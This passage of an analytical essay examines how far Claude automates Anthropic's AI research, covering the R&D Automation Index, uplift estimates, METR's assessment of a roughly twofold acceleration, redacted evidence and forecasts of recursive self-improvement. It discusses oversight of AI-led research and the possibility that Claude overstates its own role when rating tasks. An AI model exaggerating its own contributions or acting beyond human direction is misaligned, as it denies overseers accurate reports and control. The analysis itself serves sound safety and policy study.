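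Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude's judgement about goals still has large gaps, in both engineering and research. One employee thought that people's advantage for now was seeing the bigger picture beyond the immediate task. The three tests didn't measure this, since a person chose the problem in each.

### The R&D Automation Index

Tests like these show only what Claude can do under chosen conditions. In September, Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index to measure how much of the company's ordinary work Claude does.

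Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its research and development. It organised them in a task tree, which divides broad activities, such as running experiments, into progressively narrower ones, down to single jobs. Claude then used a scale of automation levels to rate how much of each task AI had done. The index reports the share of the work at each level.

Unlike one long list, a tree of tasks can show where automation is happening. A company might find that AI leads most of the monitoring of training runs but almost none of the planning, which a single percentage would hide. But Epoch AI, whose own task list and scale resemble Anthropic's, points out that even with a perfect list, researchers would still have to measure how well AI performs each task.

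The results for August 2026 were as follows.

| Level | What happens | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D |
|---|---|---|
| AI assists, or plays no part | A person does the work, with small pieces of help at most | About 10% |
| AI collaborates | Claude does large chunks under close human direction | About 64% |
| AI leads | Claude completes most of the task from a high-level request, under supervision | 26% |
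| Full autonomy | Claude does the whole task with little or no human involvement | None |

Huamani reported that about 90% of the company's research and development involved collaboration with Claude and that Claude led 26%. These add up to more than 100%, so the 90% presumably includes the work that Claude led. Subtracting gives about 64% for collaboration alone and 10% for all lower levels of involvement.

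In February, Claude had led less than 1%. If the AI-led share rose steadily from February to August, it would have been about 13% in May, when Claude was writing more than 80% of merged code. Most of that code must have come from collaboration, with an engineer deciding what to build and closely directing Claude as it wrote the code.

### How far to trust the 26%

The sample is large enough that sampling error should matter very little. Even if Anthropic had spread the 15,000 tasks over several months, the error would be only a couple of percentage points. Rating mistakes are a bigger concern, because so much of the work falls in the collaborative category, just below AI-led. If Claude mistakenly rated one in ten collaborative tasks as AI-led, and never made the opposite mistake, the true AI-led share would be about 19%.

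The February result is some evidence that Claude doesn't habitually exaggerate its own role. Claude found almost no AI-led tasks that month, even though there was probably already plenty of collaborative work to misread. This reasoning holds only if the same model rated both months with the same instructions, since a newer Claude might read an identical record more generously. Borderline cases, where a rater makes most of its errors, were probably also more common in August.

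The answer also depends on how one divides work into tasks. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether more worked proofs would improve the next model. If she gives Claude the whole question in one request and it returns with a result, Claude has led one large task. If she plans the experiment herself and sends Claude ten separate requests, a rater could describe the same work as a collaboration or as ten small tasks that Claude led from start to finish.

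The result also depends on whether one counts tasks or hours. Suppose a project has ten tasks, and Claude leads four that take an hour each while people direct six that take a day each. Claude leads 40% of the tasks, but they take up less than 8% of the hours, assuming eight-hour days. Both percentages are correct, so anyone who wants to compare companies, or to write a legal limit in terms of the index, would first have to settle such choices and then stop companies from changing them.

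The index rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, but it would be unwise to project a date for 100% from that rate. An index of this kind counts tasks that have passed a threshold. If Claude's abilities improve smoothly and many tasks are just short of the threshold, a modest improvement will push many of them past it at once. Once the easier tasks have passed, growth can slow even while the models keep improving. The speed of the change is still a reason to worry about oversight, because supervisors had half a year to get used to a kind of work that hardly existed before.

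### What "leads 26%" means

A person requested and supervised every task in the 26%, so Claude isn't running a quarter of Anthropic's research programme. Its role is comparable to that of junior staff who carry out a quarter of a research group's projects from one-line briefs, except that Claude works at all hours and produces more than the senior staff can read.

The figure also doesn't mean that Anthropic is a quarter of the way to recursive self-improvement. The tasks Claude leads are presumably the ones that were easiest to hand over, and choosing what to work on may be harder than all of them together. For the same reason, a rise to 50% wouldn't necessarily bring Anthropic much closer. The most directly relevant part of the index is fully autonomous work, which stood at zero.

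A stable percentage could hide a large change, though, because "high-level" can cover requests of very different scope. Today a high-level request might be to test whether more proofs help. Next year it might be to make the next model better at mathematics. Both would count as AI-led work under supervision, but in the second case Claude would decide whether proofs were worth testing at all, which people now regard as their decision. This is the shift in decision-making that Wheatley describes. To detect it, the company would need to record what kind of request people made as well as who carried it out.

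The index doesn't measure time saved, either. Some AI-led tasks replace work that a person would have done, while others, like the 800 fixes, would otherwise have waited indefinitely. Claude may also save more time by helping with the 64% of work that people direct closely than by leading tasks.

Outsiders can't yet check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remained quite uncertain about it.

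Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, and let them monitor measures like the index. The evaluators could check the 26% figure fairly easily by drawing 400 of the sampled tasks and asking the people who had worked on them to rate each one without seeing Claude's rating. This would give a human estimate accurate to within about four percentage points.

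## How much faster does this make AI progress?

Even if outside evaluators confirmed that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development, they wouldn't know how much faster the company's models are improving as a result. In the autumn of 2026, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the increase. Readers can check some of the evidence for the doubling but very little of the evidence about its cause, because Anthropic redacted it.

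### Code, output and capabilities

An eightfold rise in the code engineers merge doesn't necessarily mean that AI is improving eight times as fast. Uplift is how much more a person produces with AI than without it, across the whole job. Acceleration is how fast models improve now, as a multiple of an earlier rate. A huge rise in code can come with a moderate uplift and a small acceleration, because coding is only part of research and progress also depends on things other than researchers' output.

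Amdahl's law applies to one person's job as much as to a whole company, so the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the gain. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, spends half of them coding, and gets an AI that makes coding eight times faster. Her 20 hours of coding shrink to 2.5 and the other 20 hours stay the same, so the week's work takes 22.5 hours, a speed-up of 1.8. If coding had filled nine tenths of her week, the same AI would have cut 36 hours of coding to 4.5, and the week's work would take 8.5 hours, a speed-up of 4.7.

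A researcher's faster work speeds up AI progress only if it leads to better models. She may have a test ready by lunchtime instead of by Friday, but running it takes as many chips as before, and her colleagues are waiting to run their own tests on the same chips. Some progress also comes from training with more computing power, which doesn't depend on her ideas.

*My picture of the present in AI* follows the same steps with smaller numbers, putting the engineering speed-up at 1.6 times and the speed-up of overall AI progress at only 1.15 to 1.2 times. The overall figure is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour that goes into better algorithms, which also require chips for experiments. Better algorithms in turn account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, with the rest coming from larger training runs and more data.

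### What Anthropic's staff reported

The fourfold median in Anthropic's March 2026 survey is based on 130 employees' estimates of how much more they produced with AI. A question about output covers the whole job, so it avoids the main weakness of counting code. But Anthropic thinks the answers were somewhat too high, and there is good reason to doubt that people can judge this well. In METR's early 2025 trial, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had little practice with the tools, unlike Anthropic's staff, but the size of their error is still worrying.

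METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey on these grounds in its review of the company's February risk report. It objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

A controlled trial would be better than a survey, but such trials have become hard to run. METR (2026) reported that its follow-up trial was systematically missing the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, and probably also the most enthusiastic AI users. Lower pay ($50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial) may have contributed, but METR thought the main reason was that developers now expected more from AI. It therefore regarded its new estimate as a likely lower bound.

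Anthropic also gave a fourfold figure in the April system card for Mythos Preview, the technical report that accompanied the model. The writer Benjamin Todd says in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this figure is a geometric mean, not a median, and that staff had given a median of only twofold in February. The two averages can differ a lot. If five people answer 2, 2, 2, 4 and 32, the median is 2, but the single answer of 32 raises the geometric mean to 4.

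A more basic problem is that "four times as productive" is ambiguous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* lists several meanings that people confuse. The strongest is that AI helps as much as having every employee think, write, code and hold meetings at four times normal speed. A weaker one is that AI is as useful as having four times as many employees, who would get in one another's way. The weakest is that the work people did last week would have taken four times as long without AI. An engineer who made twenty charts in a morning with AI could truthfully claim to be four times as productive in this last sense, even if without AI she would have drawn only the three charts she needed and learned nearly as much.

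Redwood Research guessed, with low confidence, that in the strongest sense Mythos Preview made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times faster overall and about 1.75 times faster at research engineering alone. It also suspected that well-informed employees who had thought about the question would give a figure nearer 1.5 than 4.

To show how much depended on the answer, Redwood Research converted uplift into acceleration. Its formula for progress in algorithms is

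progress in algorithms = (labour speed)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

People working four times as fast improve algorithms about 2.15 times as fast if they have the same computing power. Redwood Research attributes two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs. If only the algorithmic part speeds up, overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast. To double the overall pace, people would have to work about 5.3 times as fast.

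This conflicts sharply with Anthropic's system card, which put the uplift needed to double the pace of progress at roughly ten times what the company observed, or about fortyfold. By Redwood Research's formula, a fortyfold uplift would make progress more than five times as fast. Anthropic may have meant that the survey was so loose, staff would have to answer "forty" before the true effect reached two. That would be a reasonable view of a vague survey, but then it's odd that the card described the fourfold result as consistent with the company's own experience.

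### Working backwards from the code

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to avoid relying on opinions by inferring uplift from the eightfold rise in code. Others at METR disagree with the result, and Kwa notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

Kwa treats research as a product of code and everything else, and uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function:

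research output = (code)^*a* × (other work)^(1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa sets at half. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

That is well above the 1.8 from Amdahl's law, even though both calculations start with the same two numbers, 8 and one-half. Amdahl's law gives a lower figure because it holds the mix of tasks fixed. The researcher who finishes her old week in 22.5 hours can do 1.8 times as much of everything, so she writes only 1.8 times as much code. Even an infinitely fast AI could only double her code if the mix stayed the same. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code, so their mix must have changed. Perhaps extra code can replace some other work, as when a researcher runs ten quick experiments and spends less time thinking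 about which one to run. Or perhaps much of the extra code isn't worth much. Kwa's estimate relies on the first explanation.

In the model, the uplift hardly depends on how well code replaces other work. If code replaces that work badly, researchers have little use for more of it and shift their time elsewhere, spending only 17% of it on coding. AI must then make coding about 23 times faster per hour to produce an eightfold rise in code output, and the uplift is about 2.75. If code replaces other work well, researchers spend more of their time coding, so AI needs to make coding only about five times faster to produce the same rise, and the uplift is about 2.9.

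The estimate depends far more on the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If Claude's code is as wordy as the code in METR's trial, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and he thinks the true figure is probably above two. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, suggested that code might be 1.5 times longer and that perhaps half of it had very little value. That would leave about 2.7 times as much useful code and an uplift of 1.6, close to Redwood Research's guess. Rush's assumptions are plausible, since Kwa reports that people at METR also generate plenty of barely useful code that they would never write by hand, and that coding has become more fun, which could lead people to do too much of it.

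On the other hand, Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code. Anthropic's staff also use Claude to read results and plan experiments, so the real uplift could be higher.

Putting each of these uplifts into Redwood Research's formula gives the following rates of progress, if computing power grows as it would have anyway.

| Uplift | Where the figure comes from | Progress in algorithms | Overall AI progress |
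|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Redwood Research's guess for Mythos Preview | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 2.5 | Kwa's central estimate from the code | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff in March 2026 | 2.1 times | 1.8 times |
| 5.3 | Redwood Research's requirement for a doubling | 2.5 times | 2 times |
| 40 | The requirement implied by Anthropic's system card | 7.6 times | 5.4 times |

The figures in the last column are less exact than they look. Redwood Research considers exponents for labour between 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and across that range a fourfold uplift could result in progress at anywhere from 1.3 to 2.1 times the old rate. If progress depends more on chips than on researchers, even very large gains in productivity would speed it up only a little.

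### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Measuring the models directly avoids this chain of guesses. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

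Anthropic also gave METR measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts for a future model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as calling this access unprecedented. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

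METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This type of index combines many benchmarks by estimating how hard each test is and how capable each model is. It can then place models on one scale even if they took different tests, and it can keep measuring progress after older tests become too easy.

Since October 2025, Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The recent rate is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

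That confidence interval accounts for scatter in the scores, but not for the analyst's choices about which models and benchmarks to include and how to fit the trend. When METR tried other reasonable choices, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, which the confidence interval alone seems to exclude.

Including models from every developer lowered the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent speed-up is probably an artefact. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case including the rivals' models distorts the comparison and 1.9 is the better figure. The choice between these explanations matters about as much as all the statistical uncertainty.

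METR's overall judgement, based partly on the redacted evidence, was that Anthropic was likely improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it. The judgement concerns well-specified tasks, where it is clear whether the model succeeded. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported more broadly that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That wording could suggest that models arrive twice as often or are twice as useful, but METR claimed neither. Lorica is right to question how far the result extends to messier work, particularly because choosing what to research is messy too.

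Even so, the finding was well above what some careful observers had expected. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula for progress Redwood Research had published, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Anthropic had come closer, estimating a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its system card for Opus 5.5 about six weeks before METR published.

### A jump or a faster climb?

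One unusually good model, such as Mythos Preview, can make a trend line steeper. When Anthropic compared its models with the trend up to Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, equal to about five months of progress at the old rate. Opus 4.7, released later, scored only 1 point above it. Based on those scores, Anthropic might have built one much larger model and otherwise continued as before.

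According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see a one-time jump with Mythos, but the unreleased models that METR was able to include continue to improve at the faster rate. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Using scores METR published, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data well. This fit shows progress speeding up, but by less than METR estimated. The post notes that two internal models share dates with public ones, and takes them to be versions of the same underlying models. If so, not all the points on the graph are independent evidence.

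The pace could also have increased for reasons unrelated to AI doing research, such as the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI had found that, on three of four measures of capability, these models' results fitted a one-off jump followed by improvement about two to three times as fast as that of other models. The fourth measure, based on a set of tests called WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

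After METR's report appeared, nostalgebraist used this history to offer a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of notes begun that year. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the same benefit a year late. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents weren't good enough in 2024.

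This objection is serious because if AI assistance doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI, whose researchers also rely heavily on agents, should have sped up a second time. A second doubling would have brought the industry's overall trend to four times its original rate by now, but nostalgebraist sees no such break. However, the public trend omits OpenAI's unreleased models, and Anthropic's own acceleration also looks weaker when its internal models are excluded. METR saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and on how much computing power the company used for each kind of training. Those data could show whether a late start on reasoning explains the change, but readers don't have them.

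### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. That percentage refers to the increase in pace, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI supplies about 0.8 of the increase, and without it Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

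To separate AI's effect from other causes, one has to check which inputs changed their rate of growth. Anthropic was already buying more chips and hiring more people each year before October 2025, so chips and staff could explain a faster pace only if they began growing faster. METR had data on both training compute and headcount. Lorica reports that METR was confident training compute hadn't grown fast enough to explain the acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes Anthropic's human workforce as growing at more or less its old rate. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

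With those two inputs ruled out, the remaining possible causes include AI, better training methods, a late start on reasoning, and luck. METR thought that factors other than AI had influenced the initial speedup in late 2025, but it credits AI with keeping the pace high since. According to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this conclusion. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence on the cause.

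Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly get faster has a strong incentive to buy more chips for experiments (as distinct from training the finished models), because the researchers would otherwise be left waiting for experiments to run. On this view, some of the gain that METR credits to AI came from the extra chips, and AI's share falls below half.

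In Redwood Research's formula, which Tadepalli also uses, the exponents assign 55% of the combined effect on algorithms to labour and 45% to chips if labour and experiment compute speed up by the same factor. Applying that split to METR's 80% gives AI a direct share of 44%. But the chips would matter partly because AI had made them worth buying. Their effect could fairly count as AI's when estimating what would have happened without AI, but not when asking whether AI could have doubled the pace with a fixed supply of chips. Tadepalli's argument also relies on what Anthropic had an incentive to do, and the company's actual spending on experiments would be better evidence.

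Cotra works in the other direction, from METR's result to what it implies about Anthropic's researchers. Training compute also contributes to capabilities, but its growth hasn't sped up, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace of progress. Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally to algorithmic progress. If the supply of chips for experiments grows only at its old rate, labour must speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or about four to nine times.

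The uplift needed to hold the new pace grows over time, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Hiring at the usual rate used to make up for the growing difficulty, but a company finding improvements twice as fast runs into the harder ones twice as soon. Cotra puts the uplift needed by the autumn of 2026 at very roughly tenfold, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold from internal models.

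The match is weaker evidence than it looks. The twelvefold figure is self-reported, like the fourfold one, and people who overestimated their gains in spring may well have done so again in autumn. Cotra's tenfold figure assumes that AI caused the doubling, which is disputed. If AI supplied only the 0.8 that METR suggests, Redwood Research's formula requires an uplift of just over four, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. That is close to what staff reported in March, when the models were weaker. A large uplift by October is therefore believable, but nobody outside Anthropic can say whether it was fourfold or twelvefold.

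### What readers can't check

Readers can use the graph of AECI scores and METR's account of its methods and conclusions to dispute how steep the trend is, as several have done. It is much harder for them to dispute what caused it. METR published a table describing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as whether a shortage of chips would soon hold back research. METR reported finding no clear bottlenecks, but readers can't check this for themselves.

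Anthropic's stated worry about helping other developers is a legitimate reason for secrecy. A detailed explanation of how a company doubled its pace would help others do the same, and publishing it might worsen the race that Anthropic's leaders warn about. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, so outsiders can't tell which concern led to any particular redaction.

In August, Anthropic's public risk report said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

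The public statement accurately described the central estimate. But nobody can measure acceleration well enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference matters because Anthropic's rules attach consequences to a doubling, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

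METR had some protection against being used to endorse a conclusion it couldn't support. It could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended significantly on that material. Without those rights, readers would have seen a graph and a verdict, and might have assumed that the graph fully justified the verdict. They still can't judge the redacted evidence themselves. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for it, which would let Congress judge the evidence too without revealing it to Anthropic's rivals.

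## How close is AI to building its successor without people?

METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before. Even if that is right, Anthropic may still be far from a model that can build the next one alone. In Anthropic's June report, Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures, which differ mainly in how much of the work people still do.

In the first scenario, progress stalls and today's abilities spread through the economy. Growth that looks exponential may be the early part of an S-curve, which later flattens. Perhaps more data and chips can't produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, and someone will have to replace the Transformer, the network design behind all current frontier models. Or a shortage of chips and electricity may hold back models that could otherwise keep improving. Favaro and Clark still expect large changes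 in this scenario, because a company of 100 people could increasingly do the work of 1,000.

In the second scenario, AI does most of the work of developing AI, while people set the research direction and judge the results. The same 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Favaro and Clark think the evidence points to this scenario. The third is full recursive self-improvement, where people mostly check the work of a "virtual lab" run by AI.

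Favaro and Clark include the stall for completeness but think it unlikely, because every ability they can measure has followed the same curve, which has not bent yet. One example is the time horizon, METR's measure of the longest task, in hours of a skilled person's time, that a model completes at least half the time. Claude Opus 3 managed about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 twelve hours a year after that. The increase was about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, but three models are too few to show that the curve is bending. According to Anthropic, the broader trend has sped up, from doubling every seven months to doubling every four.

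An S-curve also looks exponential until it flattens, so this record can't rule out a stall. A slowdown would also be hard to spot, because the best models now get nearly full marks on several of the tests that Favaro and Clark cite, so those tests can no longer show a change of pace. But there was no sign of a stall by November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

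### Is choosing the problem what matters?

Favaro and Clark themselves raise the main objection to the third future, which is that people still do the most important part, choosing which problems to work on. An agent can find out overnight whether more worked proofs make a model better at mathematics. But if the model's real weakness lies elsewhere, getting that answer sooner helps little, and testing the wrong ideas ten times as fast mostly wastes computing power.

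Anthropic gives two replies. First, Clark argues that most progress is routine engineering, which Claude does very well, while ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart. Even if Claude never learns to choose problems, people could spend most of their time on that small share of the work and direct far more research than before. Second, judgement may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire, as they did with explaining why a joke is funny.

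*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) provides some independent support for the first part. Patel and Han trained small models on different combinations of public data sets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of only 3.7. Much of the work of improving data is patient collecting and filtering, which suits an AI agent. But the experiment covered only pre-training, at a tiny scale compared with a frontier model.

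However, this part of the reply is an argument for the second future, because a person still steers the hundred projects and Amdahl's law still limits the pace. Favaro and Clark's case for the third future also needs the second part to be right, and the comparison with jokes is weak. People can tell at once whether an explanation of a joke makes sense, but it may take a year to find out whether a research direction was good. Models learn fastest where feedback is quick and clear, so their judgement about directions will probably improve more slowly than their coding did.

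### Tests of research judgement

Research judgement includes designing experiments and reading their results as well as choosing problems. AI has advanced fastest at design. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models eight fixed problems in AI research and up to 40 hours of time on one chip for each attempt. The model only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote and ran the code. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who worked under the same limits and without AI help in designing experiments, and kept the best human attempt at each problem. They scored each model by a ratio:

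compute multiplier = chip time the expert needs to reach a score / chip time the model needs to reach it

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, meaning it typically matched the best expert in less than half the chip time. It also did so at about a thirtieth of the cost. With only eight problems, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend, in which the best models' multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

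The quality of the models' final results has kept doubling about every 15 months rather than accelerating in the same way, so the recent change is mostly that models reach a good answer sooner. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real gain from luck. The strongest experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

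None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature, but the experts didn't invent anything either. Like the better models, they mostly combined known methods. At least on problems of this size, good research doesn't seem to need the originality that sceptics say AI lacks.

But in *TasteVal* people had already chosen the problem and, in most of the tests, a way to score the answer. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts the model was compared with had known how their work would be scored.

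A study of alignment research had a similar result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a model, such as deception and flattery. The best AI methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results, which suggests that expert direction adds little once a benchmark defines success. But again, people chose the behaviours and the benchmarks.

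Models do much worse when they have to judge what is worth doing. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research, which experienced researchers scored from 1 to 5. The researchers then met two at a time to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and on which the researchers were confident, then asked models which proposal in each pair was better. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

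The margin of error on each model's score is about ten percentage points, so even 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing. On 74 pairs where the two proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%. If all 74 are among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how well each proposal answers it. Such a specific fault might be fairly easy to fix.

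One reader objected that *TASTE* gave neither side a fair chance. By the reader's estimate, people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote very little and couldn't search the web. A bigger problem is that nobody carried out the projects to see which succeeded. The test measures agreement with experts, so a model with better judgement than all of them could score badly. Before their discussions, the experts agreed with one another only 53% of the time.

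Even so, the scores on *TASTE* are evidence against the second part of Anthropic's reply. If judgement were rising along with other skills, models as generally capable as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol should have done clearly better than chance. Two other tests also found that models are weak at choosing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature from before 2026, then compared the proposals with what researchers published that year. The models matched the researchers in broad direction but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This test also penalises originality, since a good idea that nobody else had would match nothing. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed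 to pick better questions.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D as a whole, based on early results from a new test called InnovationEval. AI can do a great deal of research once somebody has decided what to find out and how to recognise an answer, but there is little evidence so far that it can make those decisions well.

### OpenAI's pre-training record

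In November 2026, OpenAI published data that might show AI speeding up research in another way. During pre-training, a network assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text. Its loss is the average of

−log(probability assigned to the fragment that actually came next)

so a model that predicts better has a lower loss. OpenAI gave the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on code from the company's own codebase that it had kept out of training. In an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. With natural logarithms, the average probability on the right fragment used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

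This is surprising because each further drop in loss of the same size normally takes a larger multiple of computing power than the last, so a company that increases its computing power at a steady rate should see its loss curve flatten. Something else must have changed at OpenAI, and AI-assisted research is an obvious candidate.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model codenamed Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of mostly human ideas and then used computing power it already had for a few larger runs. The record fits this well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*,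 points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and seven times a very slow rate is less dramatic than it sounds.

If OpenAI was catching up, the fall should slow in 2027 once the backlog runs out, whereas improvements found by AI could keep it going. Until then, gw's explanation seems safer because it relies only on events that people already knew about. The measurement may also be unreliable. OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how the company's models split text into fragments.

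Loss is also a poor guide to whether a model can do research. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in December and noted that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the stage where models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. OpenAI's models became much more capable between 2023 and 2025 while their loss hardly changed.

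### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation of METR's findings about Anthropic leads to superintelligence within a year, by about November 2027.

Cotra starts from two of METR's judgements, that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed and that AI is the main reason it remains fast. From these, Cotra infers that the uplift from AI is very roughly tenfold, and doubts that hiring any number of people could have achieved as much. Cotra then argues that better models should increase the uplift again, which should bring still better models sooner, and so on.

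A simplified example, not Cotra's own calculation, shows how this could take only a year. If one step is the progress Anthropic used to make in a year, a step takes six months at the doubled pace. If each step doubles the pace again, the next ones take three months, six weeks, three weeks and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 12 months. If each step increases the pace by only a quarter, the total is 30 months.

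So the extrapolation depends on how much each step adds to the pace, which METR didn't measure. METR compared a recent period with an earlier one, and that shows only a single change of speed. If the acceleration were compounding, the recent part of Anthropic's trend should curve upwards. nostalgebraist sees something closer to a straight line after a sudden break, though a year of scattered scores is too little data to tell which it is.

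Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out what compounding would require. They ask when AI progress would keep speeding up by itself, without any growth in staff or in computing power for training. Their condition, in words, is

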